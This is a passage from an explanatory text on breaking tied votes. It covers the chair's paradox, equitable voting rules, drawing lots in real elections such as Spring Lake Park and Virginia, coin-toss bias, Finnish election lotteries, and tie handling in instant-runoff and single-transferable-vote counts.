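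The stricter test seems more sensible here. Voter 3 does better by voting for a than for c only if the chair votes for b and voter 2 votes for a, which would take two mistakes at once. A single mistake, voter 2 voting for c, makes c the better choice. The equilibrium that favours the chair therefore holds only if voter 2 is far more likely to vote by mistake for their last choice than for their second.

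Real people don't vote very closely to what the paradox predicts. Granic and Wagner had 96 participants at the University of Konstanz play this game four times, in groups of three that never met twice. The participants knew everyone's payoffs, which in one version were €17 for the first choice, €12 for the second and €7 for the last. The chair's favourite won 56% of the elections and the chair's last choice won 40%. Groups cast exactly the votes that theory predicts in only 37% of the elections.

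Much of the gap came from one ordinary member siding with the chair against their own interest. The chair's favourite won 52% of the time when the computer assigned the role at random, and about 60% when participants earned it by scoring well in a word-coding task. So people gave some deference to a chair who seemed to deserve the position. In a second experiment, calling the tie-breaker "chair" instead of "member" made no difference.

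Four rounds is a short time to learn a game like this, and a standing committee plays it for years. But standing committees can also make deals and return favours, which the experiment ruled out. I wouldn't advise anyone to turn down a casting vote because of the paradox. A sounder conclusion is that the Banzhaf index, which counts how often a vote is decisive, can mislead people about who gets what they want once there are three options and people vote strategically.

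Tie-breaking power also matters less when members share a goal. Granic and Wagner cite experiments with mock monetary policy boards whose members all wanted the same outcome. The experiments found no effect of giving the leader a tie-breaking vote.

### Equal influence without anonymity

A casting vote for one member breaks anonymity because it treats that voter differently from the rest. Other rules also give up anonymity so that they always name one winner when the number of voters is even, but they still give every voter the same influence.

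*Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018) starts from representative democracy. Nine voters are split into three groups of three. Each group decides by majority, and the majority of the groups decides the result. If voters 1 to 5 support A and voters 6 to 9 support B, the groups {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} choose A, so A wins. If voters 5 and 9 trade ballots, A still has five supporters, but the second group switches to B, and B wins. Since the trade changes the result, the rule isn't anonymous.

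Yet no voter has a better position than any other. A voter's ballot matters if the other two people in the group disagree and the other two groups also disagree, so everyone's Banzhaf index is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Bartholdi and colleagues call a rule *equitable* if, for any two voters, some rearrangement of all the voters puts the first in the second's place without ever changing a result. Here, one can swap two members of a group or exchange whole groups. A committee with a voting chair is not equitable, because no such rearrangement puts an ordinary member in the chair's place.

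Nested majorities avoid ties only if there is an odd number of groups and each group has an odd number of voters. The total number of voters is then odd, so a simple majority avoids ties too. An even electorate needs a more sophisticated rule.

Dhar and colleagues take a solution for six voters from earlier work by Loeb and Conway. One way to describe it is to seat five voters around a table and the sixth in the middle. If there is a majority, it wins. If the vote is 3–3, two people have voted with the person in the middle. If those two sit next to each other, their side wins. Otherwise, the other side wins.

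The person in the middle has the same voting power as the other five. In a 3–3 tie, the middle person's side wins if its other two members are neighbours. This is true of five of the ten possible pairs from the people around the table, so the person in the middle wins half of all 3–3 ties, as does everyone else. Each person's Banzhaf index is 5/16. If one of the six were instead a voting chair who also had the casting vote, the chair's index would be 5/8 and the others' 1/4.

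Suppose a rule for four voters follows the majority when there is one and picks a winning pair for every 2–2 split. Such a rule can't put each voter in the same number of winning pairs. Four people can split 2–2 in three ways, so there are three winning pairs with six places in all, and four people can't share six places equally. Six people can split 3–3 in ten ways, which gives ten winning trios with 30 places, or five each. For any even number of voters, the places can be shared equally unless that number is a power of 2.

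Dhar and colleagues turned this into a complete answer for two-candidate rules that are resolute and neutral, and under which an extra vote never hurts the candidate who receives it. Such a rule can give all voters equal Shapley–Shubik indices for every number of voters above 1 except the powers of 2. Such a rule can give them equal Banzhaf indices for every number except 2, 4 and 8.

The two answers differ at 16, 32, 64 and so on. At these sizes, equal influence requires a rule that sometimes lets a minority win. Such a rule can equalise the Banzhaf indices, which depend only on how many winning groups each voter belongs to. The Shapley–Shubik index gives groups of different sizes different weights, and a parity argument shows that the weighted sums can't be equal when the number of voters is a power of 2.

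Equal indices are a weaker requirement than equitability, which requires voters' positions to be fully interchangeable. According to Dhar and colleagues, determining which even numbers of voters allow a resolute, neutral and equitable rule is a famous open problem. It goes back to a 1960 conjecture by Isbell.

### Why electorates don't use these rules

Bartholdi and colleagues point out that France, India, the United Kingdom and the United States use variants of nested majorities, in which constituencies elect representatives who then vote. These countries use them to run legislatures rather than to break ties, and their voters don't have exactly equal influence because constituencies differ in size and turnout.

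A more basic problem with the tie-breaking versions is that they are incompatible with a secret ballot. In the six-voter rule, the result of a 3–3 tie depends on who voted for whom, so somebody has to know how each person voted. That is fine for a board that votes by show of hands.

Unpredictable turnout is a problem here too, because each number of voters needs its own rule. A single spoiled ballot would mean redefining every remaining voter's position.

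Giving up anonymity also lets whoever assigns the positions influence the result. In the nine-voter example, four supporters of B can win if two are in one group and two in another. Only 27 of the 126 ways of placing them produce this split, or about 21%, but someone who knows how people will vote and draws the groups can choose one of those 27, as in gerrymandering. According to *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice* (2024), Kivinen proved that, among rules that meet a certain standard of equality between pairs of voters, anonymity is equivalent to several kinds of resistance to manipulation by groups.

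Equal influence also permits some strange rules. Bartholdi and colleagues describe one that places the voters in a circle and elects the candidate with the longest unbroken run of supporters, with majority rule as a fallback. All positions in the circle are equivalent, but with 10,000 voters, a well-placed group of 199 can defeat all the others combined. They prove that no equitable rule lets a group smaller than the square root of the electorate guarantee a win, which for 140 million voters is nearly 12,000 people.

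Requiring more equality among voters can bring ties back. If every pair of voters must have the same joint role as every other pair, then for almost all electorate sizes majority rule is the only neutral rule in which one extra vote always breaks a tie. If the same must hold for every group of six, majority rule is the only such rule for any electorate size. Majority rule can tie when the number of voters is even.

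A small committee with fixed membership and open voting could still adopt the six-voter rule, which would be fairer to the members than a voting chair. But the committee would first have to assign the seats. All the seats carry equal influence before the votes are known, but the assignment decides which side wins a particular 3–3 split, so members who can guess how the others will vote would argue about it. The obvious solution is to draw lots for the seats, but a committee willing to do that could just as well toss a coin when a tie occurs.

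## Drawing lots and tossing coins

A *draw by lot* gives each tied candidate the same chance, whether officials use a coin, a pack of cards or slips of paper. It treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, and it always produces one winner. No tie-breaker based only on the ballots can do all three for every electorate, but with a draw the winner depends partly on chance.

### Equal chances, unequal results

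With a random tie-breaker, a profile determines each alternative's chance of winning instead of a single winner. Under majority rule followed by a coin toss, the profile (a, a, b, b) gives a and b a 1/2 chance each. These chances stay the same if two voters trade ballots, so the procedure is anonymous. If a and b swap names, each still has a 1/2 chance, so the procedure is also neutral.

The symmetry argument from the impossibility proofs also applies to lotteries. If renaming the candidates turns x into y but leaves the same ballots, ignoring who cast them, an anonymous and neutral rule must give x and y equal chances. Each candidate must therefore have a 1/2 chance in a 970–970 tie and a 1/3 chance in the three-voter Condorcet cycle. If the ballots distinguish the tied candidates, a rule that gives them unequal chances can also be anonymous and neutral.

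A draw gives the office to one of two candidates with the same number of votes, so the same ballots might elect the other candidate if the draw were held again. People who doubt a vote count can ask for a recount, but tossing the coin again wouldn't show whether the first toss was fair, so that evidence has to come from how officials ran the draw.

### Spring Lake Park: a draw, a recount and a lawsuit

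In the mayoral election in Spring Lake Park, Minnesota, on 3 November 2026, Mayor Robert Nelson and his challenger, Halyn Roth, got 1,401 votes each. Write-in candidates got another 13, according to Sanders. Minnesota law requires a city's canvassing board, the body that certifies the count, to settle a tie by lot. Keefer (2026), in *A Minnesota city's mayoral race ended in a tie*, reports that the city had already scheduled a hand recount for 17 November in case the loser wanted one.

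The city council, which is also the canvassing board, met on 9 November to review the results and hold the draw. The city administrator, Daniel Buchholtz, put each name into a film canister so that the two would feel the same. A council member, Barbara Goodboe-Bisschoff, then pulled the canister with Nelson's name out of a bag. Roth asked for a recount within minutes, according to MPR News' *Spring Lake Park mayor wins tied race by drawing. Challenger seeks recount* (2026). Roth called the draw as fair as it could be, but Nelson called the process flawed.

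Voting machines can miss a vote if, for instance, the voter crosses out one oval and fills in another. In a hand recount, people judge from the paper what the voter meant. Both candidates set aside several ballots for review and agreed on all but one, which had a clear pen mark in Nelson's oval and a small dot in Roth's. Buchholtz advised the council to count it for Nelson, but the council voted 3–1 to reject it, with Nelson abstaining. Ken Wendling, who voted to reject it, told MPR News (*Spring Lake Park Mayor decision could be taken to court*, 2026) that the mark for Nelson was less distinct than the voter's marks in other races.

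That made Roth the winner by one vote. Nelson sued to have the ballot counted, but on 3 December a judge dismissed the case on technical and jurisdictional grounds without ruling on the ballot (MPR News, *Judge dismisses legal challenge in Spring Lake Park mayor election*, 2026). Roth takes office in January.

Because the draw came first, the council's ruling on one ballot decided the election. If the ballot counted, the tie stood and Nelson, who had already won the draw, was elected. If it didn't, Roth won. Had the recount come first, counting the ballot would have led to a draw, with an even chance for each candidate. Holding the draw first therefore doubled the ballot's value to Nelson. If Roth had won the draw, Roth would have been elected whether or not the ballot counted.

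Drawing the lot before or after a recount makes no difference to the candidates' chances, averaged over both results of the draw, as long as the loser always asks for a recount. But the people who rule on a disputed ballot should not know who won the draw. In a city where the council both draws the lot and judges the ballots, that is a good reason to recount first. Drawing first saves the city a recount if the loser accepts the result.

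### Virginia, 2017

In Virginia, a disputed ballot created a tie instead of breaking one as in Spring Lake Park. A December 2017 recount of a House of Delegates race put Shelly Simonds, a Democrat, ahead of the Republican incumbent, David Yancey, by 11,608 votes to 11,607. The next day, three judges considered a ballot on which the voter had filled in the ovals for both candidates and drawn a line through the one for Simonds. They counted it for Yancey, which tied the race at 11,608 votes each.

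A Virginia statute, which Fortune (2017) quotes, requires officials to "proceed publicly to determine by lot" who wins a tied election. In January 2018 the State Board of Elections put each candidate's name in a film canister and the two canisters in a bowl. The board drew Yancey's name, so the Republicans kept control of the chamber (KERA News, 2017) with 51 of the 100 seats. If Simonds had won, each party would have had 50.

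The judges' ruling cut Simonds's chance of winning from certainty to one half. If ties went to the incumbent, it would have cut her chance to zero. When ties are broken by lot, a ruling on whether to count a single ballot can change a candidate's chance by at most one half, as long as the draw has not yet taken place.

### Where the law prescribes a lot

Published counts of the American states that use lots differ, partly because they measure different things. Johnson (2022) summarises a table by the National Conference of State Legislatures, which covers tied races for state legislative seats. Twenty-eight states settle these ties by lot or something similar, and 14 hold a new election. The governor or a state board chooses the winner in Montana, Tennessee and West Virginia, and the legislature does so in Nevada and New Hampshire. North Carolina's method depends on the number of votes, and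 New Jersey has no statute on ties. These add up to 49 states, so the summary omits one.

The Public Interest Legal Foundation (2022) and Johnson both count 28 states with lotteries. Johnson's 28 include Texas and Idaho, which requires a coin toss, but the foundation lists those two separately. Some form of lot can therefore settle a tied legislative race in 28 to 30 states. The foundation counts 13 states that hold new elections.

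The often-quoted figure of 35 states that break ties by lot comes from a 2014 Washington Post count. It probably includes states such as Maine, which use lots only for some elections. Under the *Maine Revised Statutes*, the secretary of state settles a tied primary publicly by lot, but most tied general elections go to a new vote between the tied candidates.

States also put the steps in different orders:

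- North Dakota recounts a tied legislative race first. If the tie survives, the candidates must hold a public drawing of names within five days, under the law reproduced in FindLaw's *Determining tie vote for legislative assembly*.
- Texas recounts and then holds a new election. If that ties as well, the candidates cast lots, as Texas Standard explains. They can also agree to cast lots instead of holding the new election.
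- Alabama changed its rule for cities in 2022. The city's governing body votes first, and if it can't break the tie, a judge draws lots. The bill's sponsor, Sam Jones, argued that a second election is too expensive for something so rare. Jaime Kiel, who voted against it, wanted the citizens to decide.
- Mississippi lets the loser of the draw appeal to the legislature. In 2015 Bo Eaton, a Democrat, drew the longer straw for a tied House seat. The Republican-controlled House later gave the seat to the Republican who had drawn the shorter one.

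The draw in the Mississippi case gave Eaton an equal chance, but this helped little because the opposing party held the majority and made the final decision. The majority party therefore had something close to a casting vote.

In the United Kingdom, the Representation of the People Act 1983 requires the returning officer to settle a tie between parliamentary candidates by lot as soon as any recount is over. The officer then proceeds as if the winner of the draw had received one more vote. Local elections work the same way. In 2017 the Conservatives finished one seat short of a majority on Northumberland County Council after their candidate in a tied ward lost a draw of straws. Finland also uses lots for tied council seats, often enough for researchers to study the draws statistically.

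Voters and candidates don't always like breaking ties by chance. In Carneys Point Township, New Jersey, officials let two tied candidates choose between a coin toss and a special election, and the candidates chose the election, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *One Vote Can Make a Difference* (2015). Whether a new vote is fairer than a lot depends on what a tie shows about the electorate.

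### How a draw can go wrong

Few laws describe how to run a draw, and Election Academy notes that most state and local boards have no guidelines for one. Officials therefore improvise, and the details they choose can matter.

The objects must feel the same to whoever draws them. Slips of paper can differ in size or in how tightly they are folded, which is why officials in Minnesota and Virginia used film canisters. Officials in Cook County, Minnesota, first planned to use Scrabble tiles, with Z as the winner, and then switched to a red and a blue block. A person can sometimes feel the letter on a tile but can't feel the colour of a block.

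Mixing is easy with two canisters and harder with many objects. The best-known failure to mix properly is the American military draft lottery of December 1969. Officials loaded capsules for the 366 possible birthdays month by month and mixed them too little, so men born late in the year tended to be drawn early. Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, uses numbered marbles, which the election director shakes in a bottle. In the 26-way tie in Mountville that Walker describes, each candidate had a plastic bowl on the table.

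A draw can also end in a tie. Two people who each take a card from the same pack get cards of the same rank 3 times in 51, or about 6% of the time. According to WFDD, before the draw for a tied mayoral race in Bradenton Beach, Florida, in 2016, officials announced that aces were high and ranked the suits, so no two cards could tie. Without such a rule, someone who has already seen the cards has to decide how to resolve a second tie.

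People may also distrust whoever does the drawing. Alabama's 2022 law disqualifies a judge who has openly promoted one of the tied candidates. In Spring Lake Park, Goodboe-Bisschoff learned only on arriving at the meeting that she would draw the name. She said that Nelson, one of the two candidates, had known beforehand but hadn't told her in case she stayed away. Nothing suggests that this affected the result, but a suspicious loser would seize on such a detail.

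Candidates can draw for themselves instead. WSLS (2022) describes a race in which one tied candidate drew a slip marked "elected" and the other drew "not elected". The order of drawing doesn't affect anyone's chances if the slips are indistinguishable. With 26 slips, one of them winning, the last person to draw wins only if the other 25 all miss. The probability of that is 25/26 × 24/25 × … × 1/2 = 1/26, the same as everyone else's chance of winning.

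Candidates might also refuse to take part. Margaret Gentle, the mayor of North Port, Florida, tied at 1,554 votes in 1987 and gave up the office rather than toss a coin for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's how a coin flip, a pilgrim hat and a poker game* (2017). In Kansas, the board must give the candidates reasonable notice of the draw, but the draw goes ahead even if they don't come (Kansas Legislature, *Tie votes in state and national elections*, 2023).

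### Coins tend to land the way they started

A coin toss is slightly biased toward the side that starts facing up. In 2007 Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery published a physical model of coin tossing. People don't flip a coin perfectly, so it wobbles as it spins and spends slightly more time in the air with that side up. It should therefore land that way about 51% of the time.

*Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 tosses by 48 people, who used 44 types of coin, caught them in the hand, and filmed themselves. The coins landed on the side they started on 178,079 times, or 50.8% (95% interval 50.6% to 50.9%). Heads came up 50.0% of the time, so the coins themselves were fair, and the bias depends on which side is up at the start.

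The bias also varies from person to person, with individual rates ranging from 48.7% to 60.1%. The four people above 53% had all made fewer than 4,000 tosses, and without them the average falls to 50.6%. The bias was strongest in people's early tosses and had almost vanished after about 10,000, perhaps because practice reduces the wobble. This is a problem for elections, because a county clerk who tosses a coin once every ten years gets little practice.

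The tossers knew what the study was testing, so some of them could have influenced their results. Bartoš and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the videos showed nothing suspicious and the average was so close to the prediction.

The bias matters in a tied election if a candidate calls heads or tails after seeing which side is up. With the average bias, a candidate who always called the visible side would win about 508 of 1,000 ties instead of 500. If the official tossed like the most biased person in the study, the candidate would win about 600. A fixed order would give the favoured candidate all 1,000.

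Bartoš and colleagues recommend hiding the starting side when the stakes are high. This works if the side is also random. Let s be the chance that the coin lands as it started. If the starting side is heads half the time, the chance of heads is

½s + ½(1 − s) = ½,

whatever s is. The call can also come first, as long as whoever places the coin on the thumb doesn't know what it was.

Another remedy, from the mathematician John von Neumann, is to toss the coin twice. Heads then tails elects a, tails then heads elects b, and any other result means starting again. If both tosses start heads up, and s is the chance that the coin lands on the side it started on, each of the two deciding sequences has a chance of s(1 − s), so the candidates are equally likely to win. The method takes about four tosses on average. The official must turn the coin back to heads before the second toss. If it starts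 from the side it just landed on, tails then heads has a chance of (1 − s)², and candidate a wins with probability s, the same as with a single toss.

### Running a draw that anyone can check

Most of these problems disappear if officials follow a few steps:

1. Before the draw, publish the method, which outcome elects whom, and what happens if the draw itself ties.
2. Hold it in public, and let the candidates or their representatives inspect the objects. Nebraska already requires that one or the other be present when a county settles a tied primary by lot, under the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 253* (2001).
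3. Have one person fill the containers and another, who did not see this, draw.
4. Open the losing container as well. If somebody had put the same name in both, this would reveal it.

The candidates can also produce the randomness themselves, so that neither has to trust the other or the official. Each secretly writes 0 or 1 and seals it in an envelope, and the official then opens both envelopes. If the numbers match, a wins, and if they differ, b wins. A candidate who chooses by tossing a fair coin in private has a 1/2 chance of winning, whatever the other wrote.

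This extends to any number of candidates. With three, each writes 0, 1 or 2, and the remainder after dividing the total by 3 determines the winner. The draw is fair if at least one candidate chooses at random, even if the other two work together. The procedure needs a rule for candidates who refuse to take part, such as having the official draw a number for them.

Officials can also use a random number that they don't control. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run a *randomness beacon*, a service that publishes a new signed random number every minute. A board could announce on Monday that the number published at noon on Friday will break the tie, with an even number electing candidate a and an odd number electing candidate b. Anybody could check the result. The board must name the time in advance, or it could wait for a number it liked. Similarly, in Colorado's election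 audits, people roll ten-sided dice in public to determine which ballots officials inspect.

### A random ballot instead of an equal-chance lot

A draw doesn't have to give every tied candidate the same chance. A *random ballot* tie-breaker draws one cast ballot at random and elects the tied candidate ranked highest on it. The procedure is anonymous because every ballot is equally likely to be drawn, and neutral because it doesn't depend on the candidates' names.

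In the five-voter Borda tie between x and y, three voters rank x above y and two rank y above x. These are the candidates' chances under three tie-breakers:

| Tie-breaker | x wins | y wins |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-chance lot | 50% | 50% |
| Random ballot | 60% | 40% |
| Head-to-head contest | 100% | 0% |

Unlike the equal-chance lot, the random ballot takes account of voters' preferences between x and y. However, it goes against the majority's preference 40% of the time, whereas the head-to-head contest always follows it.

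The random ballot has a clearer advantage when near-identical candidates tie. Suppose four voters cast these ballots, in which x′ is a clone of x:

- x, x′, y
- x′, x, y
- y, x, x′
- y, x′, x

Every head-to-head contest is a 2–2 tie, so all three candidates tie under Copeland's rule. An equal-chance lot gives each a 1/3 chance, so the chance that one of the clones, x or x′, wins is 2/3. If x′ had not run, x would have tied with y and had a 1/2 chance, so running a clone helps that side. With a random ballot, y's chance is 1/2 whether or not x′ runs, because two of the four ballots rank y first.

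The same idea would improve the version of ranked pairs in which one designated voter's ballot breaks ties between equal margins. If officials draw that ballot at random after the count, every voter has the same chance of being chosen, and clones still stay together.

When voters mark only one name, drawing a random ballot to break a two-way tie gives the same odds as a coin toss. In Spring Lake Park, each of the two tied candidates had 1,401 votes. Officials would redraw if they pulled out one of the 13 write-in votes, so each candidate would have a 50% chance.

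Publishing a voter's full ranking can endanger the secret ballot, because with many candidates that ranking may be unique. Officials can avoid this by drawing a ball instead of a physical ballot. For the Borda tie, they could draw from a bag of five balls, three for x and two for y.

### What Finland's lotteries reveal

People can judge whether draws are fair from the pattern across hundreds of them, but not from a single one. In *When does regression discontinuity design work?*, Hyytinen, Meriläinen and colleagues (2018) studied draws in Finnish municipal elections from 1996 to 2008.

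In these elections, each voter chooses one candidate from a party's list. The party's total determines how many seats it gets, and the candidates with the most personal votes fill them. The tied candidates had about 41 votes each on average, so ties for a party's last seat are common. The law requires a random draw to break them. Typically, a member of the municipal election committee puts on a blindfold and draws a name from a hat in front of the whole committee.

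In the four elections, 1,351 candidates tied for the last seat or seats on their party's list. The draws elected 671 of them and rejected 680. (Some ties involved more than two people. Each had at least one winner, so there were at most 671 draws.)

Hyytinen and colleagues first checked whether officials had run the draws fairly. If they had favoured their friends, or sitting councillors, the winners would differ from the losers. They barely did:

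| | Won the draw | Lost the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 39% | 38% |
| Average age | 45.4 | 45.7 |
| Sitting councillors | 29% | 31% |
| University degree | 13% | 13% |
| Average wage income | €22,521 | €22,256 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Among all candidates, by contrast, 58% of those elected were sitting councillors, compared with 6% of those who lost. The check rules out routine favouritism but could miss a few rigged draws, because the gap in the share of sitting councillors would have had to be about five percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

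Hyytinen and colleagues then used the draws to measure how much holding office helps a politician win the next election. This is usually hard to measure because people who win elections tend to be better candidates in the first place, but among tied candidates, chance alone decided who took office. In that next election, 32.9% of those who had won the draw were elected, compared with 32.5% of those who had lost it, a difference of 0.4 points (95% interval about −5 to +5). These percentages count people who did not stand again as not elected; 820 of the 1,351 candidates stood again.

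Researchers usually have no lotteries to work with, so they use a regression discontinuity design, which compares narrow winners with narrow losers and treats the result of a close race as nearly random. Hyytinen and colleagues applied the usual version of this method to Finnish candidates who had come close without tying and found a significant advantage from holding office, contrary to the lottery results. A newer version that corrects for bias gave results consistent with the lotteries.

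Losing one of these draws did not seem to hurt a candidate's prospects at the next election. This may not hold for bigger offices. The last person elected from a party list gets little publicity and has little power, while a mayor is much more visible. The study also does not measure any benefit to the party, because the candidates in each tie all belonged to the same one. Studies of two-party systems, mostly in the United States, have generally found that incumbents have an advantage.

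## Ties in the middle of a multi-round count

The draws described so far came at the end of a count, between candidates who could each win the seat. Some voting rules have several rounds of counting, and a tie can occur in any of them. Whoever breaks a tie in an early round may unknowingly decide who wins.

### Three rules that work in rounds

*Instant-runoff voting* fills one seat from ranked ballots. Australia uses it for its lower house, and the Australian Electoral Commission's *Counting the votes for the House of Representatives* (2015) sets out the steps. Officials count first preferences, and a candidate with more than half wins. Otherwise, they remove the candidate with the fewest votes, pass each of that candidate's ballots to its next preference, and count again. They repeat this until somebody has more than half. A tie matters here when two or more candidates share last place.

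The *single transferable vote* extends this to several seats. Candidates need a quota of votes to win a seat, and those who exceed it pass on their surplus, with each ballot now worth a fraction of a vote. When there is no surplus left to pass on, the lowest candidate drops out. In Scottish council elections the quota is the number of valid ballots divided by one more than the number of seats, ignoring fractions, plus one. With one seat, that is a simple majority, so instant-runoff voting is the single transferable vote for one seat. (Computer scientists often use the longer name for both.)

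*Ranked pairs* accepts head-to-head victories from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that contradict those already accepted, and eliminates no candidates. Ties arise during the count when two victories have the same margin, and they matter because accepting one victory first can rule out the other.

### A draw between B and C that elects A or C

Suppose ten voters hold an instant-runoff election. Four rank the candidates A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and three rank them C, A, B. Nobody has a majority, and B and C tie for last place.

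| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Second round if B leaves | 4 | – | 6 |
| Second round if C leaves | 7 | 3 | – |

If B is eliminated, B's three ballots go to C, who beats A by 6 to 4. If C is eliminated, C's three ballots go to A, who beats B by 7 to 3. Drawing lots to decide which of them is eliminated therefore gives A and C an even chance each of winning, and B can't win either way.

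B's supporters should hope that B loses this draw, because that elects C, their second choice, instead of A, their last. The draw also decides whether A wins the seat, even though A isn't in it.

Something very similar happened in Western Australia's 2013 Senate election, although the count there was close rather than tied. At the 50th exclusion, officials had to remove either Mr Bow, of the Shooters and Fishers, or Mr van Burgel, of the Australian Christians. Justice Hayne records that Bow led by 14 votes, 23,515 to 23,501, so van Burgel was excluded, and the last two seats went to Zhenya Wang and Louise Pratt. All the parties to the court case accepted that if van Burgel had been ahead, Wayne Dropulich and Scott Ludlam would have won those seats instead.

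A re-count then returned Dropulich and Ludlam, but officials had already lost 1,370 ballot papers, as Hayne describes. In *Australian Electoral Commission v Johnston* (2014), the High Court of Australia found that the loss had "prevented" those 1,370 people from voting. It declared the election void, and the state voted again.

Ranked pairs elects A on the ten ballots. A beats B by 7 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 3, and C beats A by 6 to 4. The first two victories have the same margin, but they don't conflict, so their order doesn't matter. If an eleventh voter ranks the candidates C, A, B, the instant-runoff tie disappears, because C has four first preferences to B's three, and C wins. But the same ballot creates a tie in ranked pairs, where B's victory over C and C's victory over A are now both 7 to 4. A wins if the count locks in B's victory first, and C wins if it locks in C's first.

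### Looking back at earlier rounds

Most election laws settle an elimination tie by comparing the candidates' votes at earlier stages of the count, and use chance only if that fails. In Scotland, the counting software automatically finds "the most recent preceding stage" at which the tied candidates had different totals and excludes whoever had fewer votes then, according to the Electoral Management Board for Scotland. If they were tied at every stage, the software prompts the returning officer to decide by lot.

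Ireland also breaks ties by looking at earlier counts, but it uses the earliest difference between the candidates, whereas Scotland uses the latest. Under the Irish Statute Book's *Electoral Act, 1992*, officials first compare "original votes", meaning the first preferences that make up the first count, and exclude the candidate with fewer. If those are equal, they use the first count at which the totals differed, and if the totals never differed, they draw lots. The Law Reform Commission's text of the rules for European Parliament elections has the same order.

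The two approaches can elect different people. Suppose 53 voters fill one seat, with these totals:

| | X | Y | Z | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| Stage 2, after P leaves | 15 | 12 | 20 | – | 6 |
| Stage 3, after Q leaves | 15 | 15 | 23 | – | – |

X and Y now tie for last place. If each candidate's supporters rank the other second, whichever of the two remains will beat Z by 30 votes to 23. The Scottish method uses the stage 2 totals, where Y was behind, so Y is eliminated and X wins. The Irish method uses the stage 1 totals, where X was behind, so X is eliminated and Y wins.

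Both methods treat voters and candidates equally, and both are easy to carry out. The Scottish method seems to fit the logic of the count better, since a transferred vote is supposed to be worth as much as a first preference, and the Irish method ignores transfers when possible. But the Scottish result depends on the order in which minor candidates were eliminated. If Q had been eliminated before P, Y might have been ahead at stage 2. Neither method uses the most relevant information on the ballots, which is how voters rank X against Y.

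Both rules tell officials to exclude "the candidate with the lowest number of votes", which is unclear in some three-way ties. Suppose the three tied candidates had 5, 5 and 7 votes at the deciding earlier stage, so that two of them share the lowest number. Officials could look further back to separate those two, or draw lots, and the results could differ.

Earlier rounds can't break the tie in the ten-voter election, because B and C tie in the first round with three first preferences each. Scotland and Ireland would both draw lots. Under Ireland's *Presidential Elections Act, 1993*, which covers a single-winner election, officials write the candidates' names on slips of paper, fold them, and exclude candidates in the order in which the names are drawn (Irish Statute Book). Whichever of B and C was drawn first would therefore be excluded.

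New York City uses instant-runoff voting in its primaries for mayor and other city offices. In *Ranked choice voting for certain primary elections*, the city charter only requires officials to resolve ties "in accordance with the election law". For hand counts, the Board of Elections' *Rank Choice Voting Manual Canvass Procedures* (2021) specifies a coin toss, but only for ties between two candidates. Commissioners assign heads to one candidate and tails to the other, and the candidate whose side lands facing up is eliminated. In the ten-voter election, B would stay in if B's side landed facing down, but B's supporters would want it to land facing up.

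Elimination ties are rarer in elections with several seats, because fractional votes make exact equality unlikely. Suppose a Scottish ward elects three councillors from 4,000 valid ballots, so that the quota is 1,001. A candidate with 1,200 votes has a surplus of 199, and each of the 1,200 ballots is transferred at a value of 199/1,200, which the rules truncate to 0.16583. After that, two candidates tie only if their totals agree to five decimal places. According to the Electoral Management Board for Scotland, this is why tied contests are very rare. Totals remain whole numbers until the first surplus is transferred, and throughout an instant-runoff count, which has no surplus transfers.

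### Removing several candidates at once

Some elimination ties can't affect the winner, and a simple test identifies many of them. If the lowest few candidates have fewer votes combined than the next candidate up, they will all be eliminated before that candidate, because none of them can catch up even with all the others' ballots. Whatever the order of elimination, each of their ballots ends up with its highest-ranked remaining candidate outside the group. Officials can therefore eliminate the whole group at once and ignore any ties within it.

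New York's charter calls this *batch elimination*. It applies to candidates who could not overtake the next-highest candidate even if they received every vote from candidates with "a fewer or an equal number" of votes. Multnomah County, Oregon, uses New York's June 2021 Democratic mayoral primary as an example. Aaron Foldenauer, Art Chang, Paperboy Love Prince and Joycelyn Taylor were eliminated together in the fourth round. Foldenauer had the most votes of the four, with 7,819, and their combined total was less than the 23,314 votes for the next candidate, Shaun Donovan.

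Ireland's presidential rule uses the same test. The ten-voter election doesn't meet it, because B and C have six votes between them and A has only four. The election doesn't meet the New York test either, since B could in principle reach six with C's votes. B can't actually win, because C's supporters all prefer A to B, but officials would be wrong to remove B for that reason. Removing B makes C the winner, and the tie leaves open whether C should win. Batch elimination is safe because it removes candidates who can't outlast anyone else in the race, which is a stronger condition than being unable to win.

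In a multi-seat election, eliminating a group of candidates together can change the count slightly. If officials eliminate them one by one, the first candidate's ballots may push someone over the quota, and later ballots then skip that person. For this kind of reason, Multnomah County does not use batch elimination in Portland city council elections. Ireland does use it in multi-seat elections, but officials must include any untransferred surplus in the group's total and must not deprive a candidate of the chance to pass a quarter of the quota.

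A cruder version removes everybody tied for last place, whether or not they could catch up. Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia, in *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, describe this as the usual practice, although the Irish, Scottish and New York rules require a different method. They note that removing everybody leads to "bizarre discontinuities". Suppose 4,000 voters put A first, 3,000 rank the candidates B, C, A, and 3,000 rank them C, B, A. If B and C are removed together, A wins with 4,000 votes out of 10,000. But if one more person votes for B, only C is removed and B beats A by 6,001 to 4,000. Likewise, one more vote for C makes C win by the same margin. So A wins only when B and C are exactly tied, and would lose if that tie were broken either way.

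### Following every branch

Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia proposed a different method in 2009, called *parallel universes tie-breaking*. Whenever candidates tie for elimination, the count continues separately for each possible choice of whom to eliminate, and every candidate who wins at least one of these counts is a winner. The term also describes Tideman's original version of ranked pairs. In the ten-voter election, the method returns A and C.

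A fixed alphabetical order would also resolve each tie, but B's place in the alphabet would then help decide whether C or A wins. Parallel universes tie-breaking is anonymous, and it restores neutrality by using every possible choice, so no candidate's name matters.

The drawback of parallel-universes tie-breaking is that it may return several winners. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with six voters: two rank the candidates A, B, C, and one each ranks them B, A, C; B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. All three candidates have two first preferences, so the count starts with three universes, one for each possible first elimination.

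- If A leaves, both of A's ballots go to B, who beats C by 4 to 2.
- If B leaves, B's ballots split evenly, and A and C tie at 3–3.
- If C leaves, C's ballots split evenly, and A and B tie at 3–3.

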